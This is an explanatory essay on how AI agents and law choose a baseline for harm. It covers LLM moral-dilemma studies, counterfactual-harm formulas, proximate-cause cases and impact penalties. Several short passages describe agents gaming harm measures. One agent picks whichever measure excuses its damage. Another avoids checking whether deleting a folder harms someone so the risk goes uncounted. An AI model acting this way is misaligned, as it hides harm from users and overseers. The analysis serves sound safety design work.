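*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of 218 dilemmas and defines inaction in a way that comes very close to an impact baseline. Inaction means not acting to change the "default trajectory", which is whatever would otherwise happen. The paper presents each dilemma in two versions with opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a car has badly injured a deer and a friend is ready to kill it painlessly. In the first version the friend waits for your instruction, and in the second the friend will go ahead unless you stop them. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the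 second, so its answers follow the default rather than a view about whether the deer should be killed.

Across thirteen models, the share of dilemmas with this pattern ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for the small open model Gemma 3 12B, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. In all three families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model showed the pattern less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% to 11%. These figures are higher than for typical dilemmas because the researchers selected cases on which moral theories conflict. The eight models in the main test averaged 30% on the selected cases and about 17% on a random sample of the whole pool. None of the thirteen was among the strongest models available by late 2026.

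Asking the eight models to reason step by step cut the average share of answers that followed the default from 30% to 14%, but raised the opposite pattern, intervening in both versions, from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the default reversed raised the share following the default to 57%. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes an agent will correct a bad baseline by thinking about a different one.

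Whether answering "no" twice is a mistake depends on the case. A stranger with no duty either way can refuse both to order the deer's death and to prevent it without any legal inconsistency. Other dilemmas in the set differ, such as one in which you owe money to a relative and, in the second version, have already scheduled the repayment yourself. Letting it go through then completes your own act, as in *Miller*, though here the result may be good. Lee and colleagues score both kinds of case the same way and say their measure doesn't imply that acting or not acting is morally better.

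How an agent must act also matters. *CORDA* (2026) describes four dilemmas that all involve sacrificing one person to save five. Models conditioned to put overall benefit first mostly complied when this meant pulling a lever, but compliance fell sharply as the act became more physically direct, up to a forced organ transplant.

Agents that carry out tasks instead have an incentive to proceed when proceeding is not justified, which *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls "compliance bias". Under common tests, an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores well, while one that stops to ask may get no credit. The paper proposes that agents pause, identify what is missing, and find a way to recover it before continuing. That is sensible for an agent about to send an email, which can wait, but pausing is dangerous in the case of the car on the bend, where there are only 1.4 seconds to act.

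## Formal definitions of harm that need a default action

In 2022 two groups of researchers published mathematical definitions of harm for machines to use. Both were responding to philosophers' counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. This is a but-for test applied to a person's welfare, so whoever applies it must choose a comparison world. One group compares the agent's action with a default action, while the other uses a default level of welfare. Neither group gives a general method for choosing the default, and in their examples the choice often depends on what somebody had a duty to do.

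### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. So 80% of patients survive with either treatment. Doctors prefer the first because everyone who dies after it would have died without it.

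Their definition captures this preference. Leaving out the patient's background circumstances, it is:

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

The agent took action a, and outcome y followed. The default action is ā, and U is the affected person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The max term equals the person's loss if they would have been better off under the default, and zero otherwise. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, b. To evaluate an action in advance, the agent averages the harm, h, over the action's possible outcomes.

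In the two-treatment example, the default action is to give no treatment, survival is worth 1, and death is worth 0. Richens and colleagues model patients as varying in three independent traits: half are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who dies | Resistant and not robust: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | Allergic: 0.2 |
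| Survival rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected harm: dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | Robust and allergic: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Expected benefit: lives, but would have died untreated | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row illustrates a theorem that Richens and colleagues prove for any action and any default:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

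The gain in expected utility over the default is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Both treatments raise the probability of survival from 0.5 to 0.8, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between saving three patients in ten and saving four while killing one.

### Putting a price on harm

To make an agent care about the difference, Richens and colleagues subtract harm from utility:

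V = U − λh

With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. In general, the agent accepts one more unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of benefit.

This "harm-penalized utility" resembles the impact penalty, with harm in place of distance from a baseline, but it counts only losses and measures them with the user's utility function, which the designer has to supply. If that function leaves out vases, breaking one is not a harm under this definition.

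A penalty can be useful even when the utility function is complete, because people may care about who caused a loss as well as how large it is. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the investment by 20.

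An assistant that penalizes variance, the usual remedy for recklessness, never takes the free $10, whatever weight it gives to variance. With a low weight it raises the stake, and with a higher one it cancels the investment. Taking the $10 would leave the market's variance in place, and this assistant is penalized for all of it. Cancelling Alice's investment is interference, like taking the sushi off the belt. An assistant that penalizes harm, with leaving the investment alone as its default, takes the $10 once λ, the weight on harm, is above about 12. Below that it still multiplies the stake by 20, so the definition makes an agent cautious only if the weight is large enough.

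Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials. The default was a zero dose. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowered the recommended dose to 17.3 mg. Near the best dose, raising the dose slightly adds almost nothing to the average effect but makes patients' responses more variable. A lower dose could therefore cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by 2%.

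That reduction is large in proportion but small in absolute terms. Under the model's parameters, the expected harm at the best dose is about 0.005 points on a symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. "Harm" here means only symptoms that are worse than they would have been without the drug, so it excludes side effects.

### What outcome data cannot show

Training an agent on ordinary feedback that marks down harmful choices doesn't reliably avoid these problems. Theorem 4 in Richens and colleagues' paper covers any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, which includes ordinary reward functions and human ratings. For every such score, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a needlessly harmful action count as optimal, even if the agent were retrained on the same score after the change. An action is needlessly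 harmful if another available action does less expected harm and has at least as much expected utility. The theorem requires a default and at least two other actions, none of which is always better or always worse than another.

Treatment 2 shows why. Suppose a trial finds 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it. If the patients allergic to the drug would all have died anyway, the drug harms nobody. If they would all have lived, it kills 20 of every 100 patients, all of whom would otherwise have survived. The trial results are identical in both cases, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A score based on those results must rank the actions the same way in both cases, even if the less harmful action differs. The proof constructs such a pair of environments for any score.

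The theorem proves that a damaging change exists, but not that an agent is likely to meet one. The harm-penalized utility avoids the problem because it uses a causal model, which contains information the data lacks. If the model is wrong, the measured harm is wrong too. When no good model is available, Richens and colleagues suggest using the largest harm consistent with the data. In this example, survival rates alone put the expected harm of either treatment between 0 and 0.2. An agent using the upper limit would rate the two treatments as equally harmful, because it can't distinguish them without knowing how treatment 2 kills people.

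Overseers face the same difficulty when they try to infer what an AI system believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much counterfactual harm a system expects, under its own model of the world, from a decision compared with a baseline decision. Even if the system correctly predicts the results of each action, its behaviour only narrows the answer to a range. For example, someone who watched a medical system prescribe treatment 2 could not tell from the survival figures whether the system expected the treatment to kill patients who would otherwise have lived.

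### Golf clubs, bystanders and doctors

The default action matters most in cases of omission. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. The philosophers' account implies that she harmed him, because he would have been better off if she had given them to him. Most people would say that she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues reach that answer by making "not giving the clubs" the default, because Alice has no obligation to give them. Her action is then the same as the default, so the harm is zero.

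In the second version of the example, Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. The default is now to hand them over, so if having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob, Alice harms him by 1 if she keeps them. The causal model is the same in both versions, since Bob has the clubs if and only if Alice hands them over. Only her duty has changed, because of the sale.

The same thing happens when a patient dies untreated. A bystander who has no duty of care and does nothing causes zero harm, because the default is no treatment. A doctor who does nothing when guidelines require treatment 1 causes a harm of 0.6, because the default is treatment 1, which would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated. Whoever applies the formula must first establish, as a court would, who had a duty to act.

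However, duty doesn't always determine the default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero because the doctor did so. Richens and colleagues instead use no treatment as the default, because they are asking about the drug rather than the doctor's conduct. The harm is then 0.5, since half of allergic patients would have survived untreated.

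A court would not need to switch defaults in this way, because it assesses carelessness and causation separately, whereas the formula produces a single number. A doctor who follows accepted guidelines has normally not been careless, so a negligence claim would fail whether or not the drug caused the death.

### The thief who robs first

Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost them anyway, so by the basic formula Alice did no harm. This is pre-emption, as in the case of the house that burns down an hour before a second fire arrives.

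Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring harm along only some causal paths. Alice's robbery affects Bob directly by taking his clubs, and indirectly by leaving Eve with nothing to steal. To measure the direct harm, they imagine that Alice doesn't rob Bob but keep Eve's behaviour as it actually was. Eve didn't rob him, so in this comparison Bob still has his clubs, and Alice's direct harm is 1. This method resembles the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation, which also holds part of the real history fixed. It doesn't help if two thieves grab the clubs at the same moment, because the other thief's robbery actually happened and is therefore held fixed.

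Someone also has to decide which paths to count. Richens and colleagues compare two stories that philosophers use to illustrate "preventing worse":

- Bob has $2. Alice sees that Eve, a better thief, is about to take both dollars. She steals $1 first, which makes a second theft impossible.
- Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her but can shoot Bob, which gives him a painless death.

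Both stories have the same causal model. Bob's outcome is worth 2 if neither woman acts, 1 if Alice acts, and 0 if only Eve does. Total harm compares Alice's action with what would have happened if she had not acted. Eve would have acted, so Bob would have had 0 instead of 1, and Alice did no harm. Direct harm is calculated as if Eve would still have done nothing, so Bob would have had 2, and Alice did a harm of 1.

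Most people would probably say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. Neither direct harm nor total harm gives both answers, so Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. Their reason is that Alice fired to stop what Eve would have done. That is sensible, but it depends on Alice's purpose, which the model doesn't include.

A designer who uses one measure for every case will get some cases wrong. Under total harm, an agent that deletes a database just before another agent would have done so counts as harmless. An agent that floods a room to put out a fire gets no credit for stopping the fire under direct harm. If the agent could choose which measure to use, it could excuse almost any damage by predicting that something worse would have happened otherwise.

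### Harm as falling below a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's actual utility is below the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one. "Caused" has its Halpern–Pearl meaning.

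The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not really have led to something worse.

Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. It will hit the vehicle in 8 seconds, but its design standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The manufacturer has therefore let the software choose only between carrying on and steering into the safety fence. The car steers into the fence, and Bob is injured. His utility is 0.5, compared with 0 for hitting the vehicle and 1 for no injury.

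If the default is no injury, the first condition holds because Bob's outcome of 0.5 is worse than the default of 1. For the second condition, Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle. Given that fact, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence. Steering therefore caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1, so the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because carrying on would in reality have led to the worse crash. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

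Bob objects that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the vehicle. If the model includes an alert as a third option, and if Bob is right about his driving, the harm becomes strict. The definition shows exactly what the two sides disagree about but doesn't settle the dispute. It also gives manufacturers a reason to leave options out, because if a car is designed so that it cannot alert the driver in time, an alert no longer counts as something the car might have done.

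The default utility depends on expectations as well as duties. Beckers and colleagues point out that a waiter who gets no tip is plausibly harmed in the United States, where most customers leave one, but not in a European country where tips are unusual. They accept that people may disagree about the right default, for instance about euthanasia, and see this flexibility as an advantage. The default utility is close to the position a person was entitled to be in, a baseline Steel rejected as uninformative.

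### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action can never be harmful. Their example is a doctor who correctly prescribes a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that using an action as the default doesn't imply it is harmless in general. To find out what the drug did, one can compare it with no treatment. This reply resolves the example only for someone who already knows which comparison to make.

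Beckers and colleagues also object that a modeller who can choose the causal paths can tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose them. The reply is that statisticians who estimate treatment effects also have to specify a comparison and a set of paths. This is a good defence of the definition as a research tool, but a weaker defence of using it to guide an autonomous agent, which may have to act without a statistician to frame the question.

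Richens and colleagues argue that rival definitions classify some harmless decisions as harmful. In one example, an officer on a riverbank decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death and therefore as harm. A court would probably agree with Richens and colleagues, because even if the officer had a duty to attempt a rescue, an attempt would not have prevented the death, as in *Barnett*.

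Another objection is that Beckers and colleagues compare an action with every available alternative. Some patients who die after treatment 1 would have survived with treatment 2, so giving treatment 1 can count as harm even though it makes nobody worse off than no treatment. With the three independent traits described earlier, 16 patients in 100 die under treatment 1 but would have lived under treatment 2. The same number die under treatment 2 but would have lived under treatment 1 or with no treatment. By this count the two treatments are equally harmful, which removes the distinction that doctors care about. Negligence law is also less demanding, because it compares a doctor with a reasonably careful one, not one who always makes the best possible choice.

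Checking every alternative and every set of fixed facts becomes impractical in a large model. Beckers and colleagues expect the models needed to judge harm to be small. Richens and colleagues answer that this method cannot handle even their simple aripiprazole model, in which dose and response vary continuously.

### What researchers have built since

Recent work has mostly kept the comparison with a default and argued about how to use it. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, consider what happens when there are more than two options. They invent three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill, with these results:

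| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Infection resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent infection | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which would leave most patients worse off than no treatment would.

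The circle arises because this rule counts the people harmed and ignores how much each of them loses, so preventing a death counts the same as sparing someone nausea. The objection applies most directly to measures such as the share of patients harmed, which Li and colleagues penalize. Their alternative "harm value" also accounts for the size of the loss.

The harm-penalized utility prevents the circle even if the default changes after every switch. An action does no harm compared with itself, so the default's score is its expected utility. With a positive λ, the agent accepts a harmful alternative only if it raises expected utility by at least λ times the expected harm. Expected utility therefore rises with every such switch, and the agent can't return to its original default.

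Sawant and Stensrud prefer to drop the counterfactual comparison and call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average utility. This definition is easier to test, since trials can measure averages but can't show what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. However, it makes the two treatments with 80% survival equivalent again. The ranking also depends heavily on the utility function. Sawant and Stensrud show that changing the utilities of the six outcomes, without changing their order, can exactly reverse the ranking of the three options.

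*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes charging an AI agent for each risky action by comparing it with a "safe default" written into a contract beforehand. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is recording the proposed deletion without carrying it out. The operator can't change the default after seeing the charge, so it can't pick a more favorable comparison. This is a clear improvement on leaving the choice open, but saving a draft is safe only if the message can wait, and it would be a dangerous omission if the email warned of a gas leak.

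The charge also offsets losses with gains before it removes negative values, whereas Richens and colleagues count losses separately for each possible outcome. Both treatments with an 80% survival rate reduce the overall risk of death compared with no treatment, so neither would incur a charge.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) makes the role of duty explicit. Its system investigates accidents involving groups of robots and software agents. It treats an omission as a possible cause only if the agent was required to act, as when a supervising agent should have ordered a machine to stop and did not. It then reports separately whether the agent breached a duty and whether the breach made any difference. These two questions also had to be separated in the example of the doctor and the guidelines, but the system can only do this if somebody registers the duties before the accident.

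### Eighty reminders out of a hundred

An invented case shows how much depends on the default. A clinic replaces the clerk who reminded patients about their appointments with an AI agent. One day 100 patients need a reminder, and the agent reminds 80 of them. The clerk would have reminded 90. If the clinic had switched the agent off that morning, nobody would have sent reminders, because the clerk has moved to another job. The supplier's contract requires 95 reminders.

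Suppose each reminder is worth 1 to the patient who gets it. The agent's score is then the number of patients it reminded minus the number reminded in the comparison world.

| Comparison world | Patients reminded there | Agent's score | Patients harmed | Patients benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent switched off that day | 0 | +80 | 0 | 80 |
| Clerk still doing the job | 90 | −10 | 10 to 20 | 0 to 10 |
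| Contract performed | 95 | −15 | 15 to 20 | 0 to 5 |

The score is the benefit minus the harm, as in Richens and colleagues' theorem. The last two columns contain ranges because the totals don't identify which patients were missed. If the ten people the clerk would have missed are among the twenty the agent missed, ten patients are worse off and nobody is better off. If there is no overlap, all twenty are worse off and the clerk's ten are better off. The score is −10 in both cases, but the harm is twice as large in the second.

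If the default is the switched-off agent, the harm is zero however badly the agent performs. It could remind one patient and ignore the other 99 without penalty, whatever the value of λ. The other two defaults give it a reason to reach more people.

Negligence law would come closest to using the clerk as the baseline, because the clerk stopped sending reminders when the agent took over, much as Kendall stopped waving when the police arrived. The clinic could use the contract's figure in a claim against the supplier. But neither baseline shows what happened to a particular patient who missed an appointment. She would have to show that the clerk would have reminded her, and if her phone number was out of date, the clerk might not have reached her either.

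## Foreseeability and the limits of proximate cause

Suppose a patient of that clinic gets no reminder, forgets her appointment, and goes for a walk in the park, where a branch falls on her. With a reminder, she would have been in the waiting room, so if she gets one in the comparison world, the agent's lapse is a but-for cause of her injury. Yet hardly anyone would make the clinic pay for the injury or count it as part of the agent's impact.

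Agreeing on a comparison world is therefore not enough, because the differences between that world and the real one keep spreading. At the second legal stage, proximate cause, courts limit which of those differences count. They use several tests, and two famous accidents show how the tests differ.

### An explosion and a fire

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railroad employee carelessly jostled a man who was trying to jump onto a departing train, and the man dropped a package. Nobody had reason to suspect that it contained explosives. The explosion brought down heavy scales at the other end of the station, and they hit Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court refused her compensation, with Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo writing for the majority. In *What Is a Tort?*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls Cardozo's opinion the most famous in the common law.

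*The Wagon Mound* takes its name from a ship whose crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour in 1951. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Their manager stopped the work, made inquiries, decided the oil was safe, and let them carry on. Two days after the spill the oil caught fire, probably because molten metal fell on floating cotton waste, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators did not have to pay for the fire.

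### How the tests decide these cases

Under the directness test, an actor is responsible for every harm that follows from the act unless something breaks the causal chain, such as another person's free choice to do harm or an extraordinary coincidence. English courts applied a version of this test in *Re Polemis* (1921). A falling plank struck a spark in a ship's hold and ignited petrol vapour, and those responsible for the plank had to pay for the whole ship.

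The explosives were already in the package, so nothing broke the chain of causation between the push and Palsgraf's injury, and the railroad would have had to pay under this test. The Sydney fire is less clear because the welding came between the spill and the fire, but the welders didn't mean to start a fire, and the trial judge treated the fire as a direct result of the spill. The Privy Council reversed that judgment and rejected *Polemis*.

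The foreseeability test instead requires that the actor could reasonably have foreseen the harm at the time of acting. Owen (2009) quotes an early statement of the idea from 1850 by Baron Pollock, an English judge, who said that nobody should be liable for "consequences which no reasonable man would expect to follow from his conduct". Both defendants win under this test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the foreseeability test is redundant. A court that applies it has usually already found the defendant careless for ignoring harms they could have foreseen. The test adds something only if the harm that happened differs in kind from the harm that made the conduct careless. The court then has to decide whether the two are similar enough.

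The Restatement (Third) of Torts bases its rule on that comparison. Section 29, reproduced in H2O, a collection of free legal casebooks, limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", which is the harm-within-the-risk test. The drafters prefer the name "scope of liability" and, as Garmisa (2021) reports, criticise "proximate causation" as a poor name for such a limit.

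Dropping a can of nitroglycerin, for example, is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts a man's toe and he bleeds to death, his death is outside that risk. Jostling a passenger is careless because he might fall or drop something breakable, and spilling oil is careless because it fouls whatever it touches. The explosion that followed the jostling and the fire that followed the spill are outside those risks, so both defendants again avoid liability for them. The oil also fouled the wharf's slipways, and the ship's operators would still be liable for that damage.

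### Thin skulls and collapsing bridges

A person who wrongfully injures someone is liable for the full extent of the injury, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. If a man with an unusually thin skull dies from a light blow, his attacker is liable for the death, however rare the condition. This thin-skull rule is hard to reconcile with foreseeability or with section 29, because the risk of death is usually not what makes a light blow wrongful. The rule would not have helped Palsgraf, because it increases what a victim can recover for an injury, and she first had to show that the railroad was liable to her at all.

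Courts treat rare events differently if they come after the act. In *Denny v. New York Central Railroad* (1859), a railroad carelessly caused a delay, and a flood did the damage much later and further down the line. The damage would not have happened without the delay, but the railroad was not liable because the flood was a coincidence. The U.S. Supreme Court called such results "mere fortuity" in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), which H2O's *Scope of the Risk* quotes.

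| Test | *Palsgraf* | *The Wagon Mound* fire | Death from a thin skull | Delay followed by a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Foreseeability | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Harm within the risk | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| What courts decide | Not liable | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |

None of the three tests matches the last row. Matching the type of harm also fails to exclude some coincidences. In another entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher John Gardner considers a man stabbed on a dockside, who might well stagger into the water and drown. Instead, an ambulance takes him away, a bridge collapses under it, and he drowns in the river. Drowning was foreseeable, but not by that route, so Gardner treats the type of harm and the route to it as separate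 limits.

### Harm that somebody intended

According to an old maxim, no harm is too remote if the actor intended it. Someone who posts poisoned sweets across a continent is responsible for the recipient's death. Someone who deliberately uses a coincidence to cause harm can't use the coincidence as an excuse.

Ramakrishnan argues against Cardozo's reasoning on the grounds that deliberate wrongdoers are liable for more than careless ones. Cardozo held that Palsgraf could sue only for a wrong done to her personally, and that the employee could not have wronged a woman he had no reason to think he was endangering. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a would-be murderer whose shot disturbs a hidden nest of hornets, which kill both his target and a bystander. The gunman seems liable for both deaths, though nobody could have foreseen the hornets. If he had been playing carelessly with the gun instead,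 a court would be unlikely to hold him liable for the bystander's death.

Ramakrishnan concludes that the worse the conduct, the less foreseeable the harm has to be for liability. Palsgraf still loses on this view, because the employee was only careless. The principle explains why courts hold deliberate wrongdoers responsible for more of the resulting harm than careless ones. But the clearest examples are hypothetical, and Ramakrishnan concedes that such cases are unlikely to reach a court.

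The maxim suggests that any filter that makes an AI agent ignore improbable effects should have an exception for effects the agent is aiming at. Without this exception, the filter would ignore a harm that the agent was trying to cause through a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of success. To apply the exception, the designer needs a way to find out what the agent is aiming at.

### Whether the limit is a matter of fact

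American legal realists such as Henry Edgerton and Leon Green thought that judges decide who ought to pay and then call that person's conduct the proximate cause. The "first house rule" fits this description well. It made a railroad whose sparks burned down a town liable only for the houses that the sparks lit directly. The fire itself did not change when it reached the next house, and the rule's purpose was to protect a young industry from ruin.

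Formalists reply that proximate cause describes something real. Michael Moore, who denies that omissions are causes, holds that causation comes in degrees and weakens as it passes through more events. He thinks courts are wrong to trace causation further when the defendant was wicked, because moral qualities cannot contribute to causing a train wreck. Gardner thinks the contrast between policy and causation is false, because making responsibility depend on what people caused is itself a policy, and the law can choose which causal differences matter without inventing those differences.

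In 2021 the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe and the legal theorist Scott Shapiro proposed a position between the two. They argue that judges mostly apply the ordinary idea of a cause, which includes a judgement about what is normal. In one experiment they cite, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though both usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when an important message comes in. The shortage depended equally on both, but participants tended to say that the professor caused it and the assistant did not.

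Two other experiments suggest that this is not only a matter of people calling someone a cause when they want to blame them. In the first, Sue buys one of a pair of bookends and her husband Bill gets the other. Participants rated Sue as less of a cause of their owning the pair if Bill had stolen his than if he had bought it, although owning bookends is nothing to blame anyone for. In the second, Suzy and Billy arrive at a room at the same moment, and either of them alone would have set off its motion detector. Participants rated Billy as less of a cause when his boss had told him to stay away, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their ratings reflected a wish to blame him.

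Knobe and Shapiro also have a good argument against the realists. A rule against lawsuits within families may protect a drunk driver who injures his wife from her claim, but no judge would conclude that his driving did not cause her injuries. Their theory is less convincing as an account of the law, because the experiments measure degrees of causation while courts have to answer yes or no, and because some of the decisions Knobe and Shapiro examine don't fit their model.

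If they are right, a designer who trained a filter on people's judgements of what an agent caused would also be training it on those people's norms. The filter would assign more impact to a robot that took the last pen if robots were not supposed to take pens.

### An agent that cannot cross a room

An impact penalty with no limit of this kind can stop an agent from acting at all. Lindner and colleagues point out that many environments are chaotic, so tiny differences grow until they affect almost everything. A robot that walks across a room stirs the air, and eventually the weather differs from what it would have been. Every action then has an enormous impact when measured against either inaction baseline.

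Adjusting the weight λ may not help. In an invented example, a robot earns 1 point for crossing a room and loses 0.1 points if it walks round a vase. The impact measure counts a broken vase as 5 and a hurricane as 1,000. A city has a 10% chance of a hurricane next year. Moving in effect redraws the weather at random, so the chance that a hurricane comes only because the robot moved is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Even if the measure counts only losses, moving adds 90 to the expected impact.

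The robot will cross the room only if λ is below about 0.0105, since 1 must exceed λ × 95. It will walk round the vase only if λ is above 0.02, since λ × 5 must exceed 0.1. No value of λ satisfies both conditions. Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma in general terms, saying that the agent does nothing unless λ is small, in which case it may cause real side effects. They add that if designers start with a high λ and gradually lower it, the agent may go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

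One remedy is to describe the world in coarse features that leave out irrelevant detail. For instance, an agent forecasting a shop's sales doesn't need to model each customer. But changes in the weather can still show up in coarse features, and an advanced agent may develop finer ones to predict better. Leaving out the weather altogether would also hide a hurricane from an agent capable of causing one.

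A better distance measure can help too. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure lost options, and a slightly different pattern of clouds takes away very few. Lindner and colleagues write this family of measures as:

d = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is a possible goal, Vₓ is how well the agent could achieve it from a given state, and wₓ is the goal's weight. The function f turns each difference into a penalty. In attainable utility preservation, f is the absolute value and all the weights are equal.

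The measure distinguishes a hurricane from a light breeze only if the chosen goals reflect what people care about. In Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant, an agent that minimises the total mass of its waste may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Even a measure that distinguishes hurricanes from breezes still leaves the robot standing by the door if the agent calculates V from one particular predicted future.

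### Comparing odds instead of futures

Lindner and colleagues credit Armstrong and Levinstein with another approach, in which the agent compares the probability of each outcome if it acts with the probability under the baseline, averaging over every disturbance that it doesn't cause itself. The hurricane is 10% likely either way, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The vase is almost certain to break on one route and not on the other, so it counts in full. With this penalty, any λ above 0.02 makes the robot cross the room and spare the vase. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that used this idea.

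This works much like a foreseeability test, because an effect counts only if the agent's information connects it to the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts have a related rule that an act does not count as the cause of a harm unless it made that harm more probable.

The drawback is that overall odds can hide individual victims, such as the patients whom treatment 2 killed in Richens and colleagues' example.

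A filter based on section 29 would count only harms that result from whatever made an action objectionable. Crossing a room is not objectionable, so the filter would exclude the hurricane however likely it was. But someone would first have to say what is objectionable about each action, and designers turned to impact penalties to avoid doing that.

### When the system knows more than anyone

Averaging over possible futures helps only if the system is uncertain which one will happen. A system that could predict the weather perfectly would give next year's hurricane a probability of 0 or 1, so it would again be comparing two particular futures. Lindner and colleagues warn that the incentive to do nothing becomes more apparent as agents get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

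If a designer instead used the foresight of a reasonable person, as Baron Pollock did, this test would excuse the system for harms that only it can foresee. If the system knows that a trade will ruin a bank, it should not matter that no banker would have guessed. In law, too, a harm that someone actually foresaw is foreseeable, and courts expect people with special knowledge to use it. The test should therefore cover at least what a reasonable person would foresee, plus anything else the system knows.

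This rule has a strange result for a system with perfect foresight. Suppose that crossing the room would change who dies on the roads over the next ten years. The system can list the people who would die because it moved and those who would die because it stood still, and the second list is probably about as long as the first. An inaction baseline counts only the first list, so the system stays where it is, although this saves nobody overall. No court has had to judge a defendant with this kind of knowledge. Weighing both lists seems more sensible, but it no longer treats doing nothing as neutral.

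### Choosing not to look

If only foreseen harms count against an agent, it may score higher by not finding out whether an action would cause harm, depending on how the foreseeability filter works. Suppose an agent would earn 10 points for deleting a folder, but there is a 5% chance that someone still needs it, in which case deleting it would do 100 points of harm. The agent loses no points by checking, and it leaves the folder alone if it finds that someone needs it.

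| Rule for counting harm | Delete without checking | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Count every harm in proportion to its probability | 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| Ignore any harm less than 10% likely | 10 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |

The agent gains by checking under the proportional rule, but under the cut-off it does better not to check, because without a check the risk stays at 5% and is not counted.

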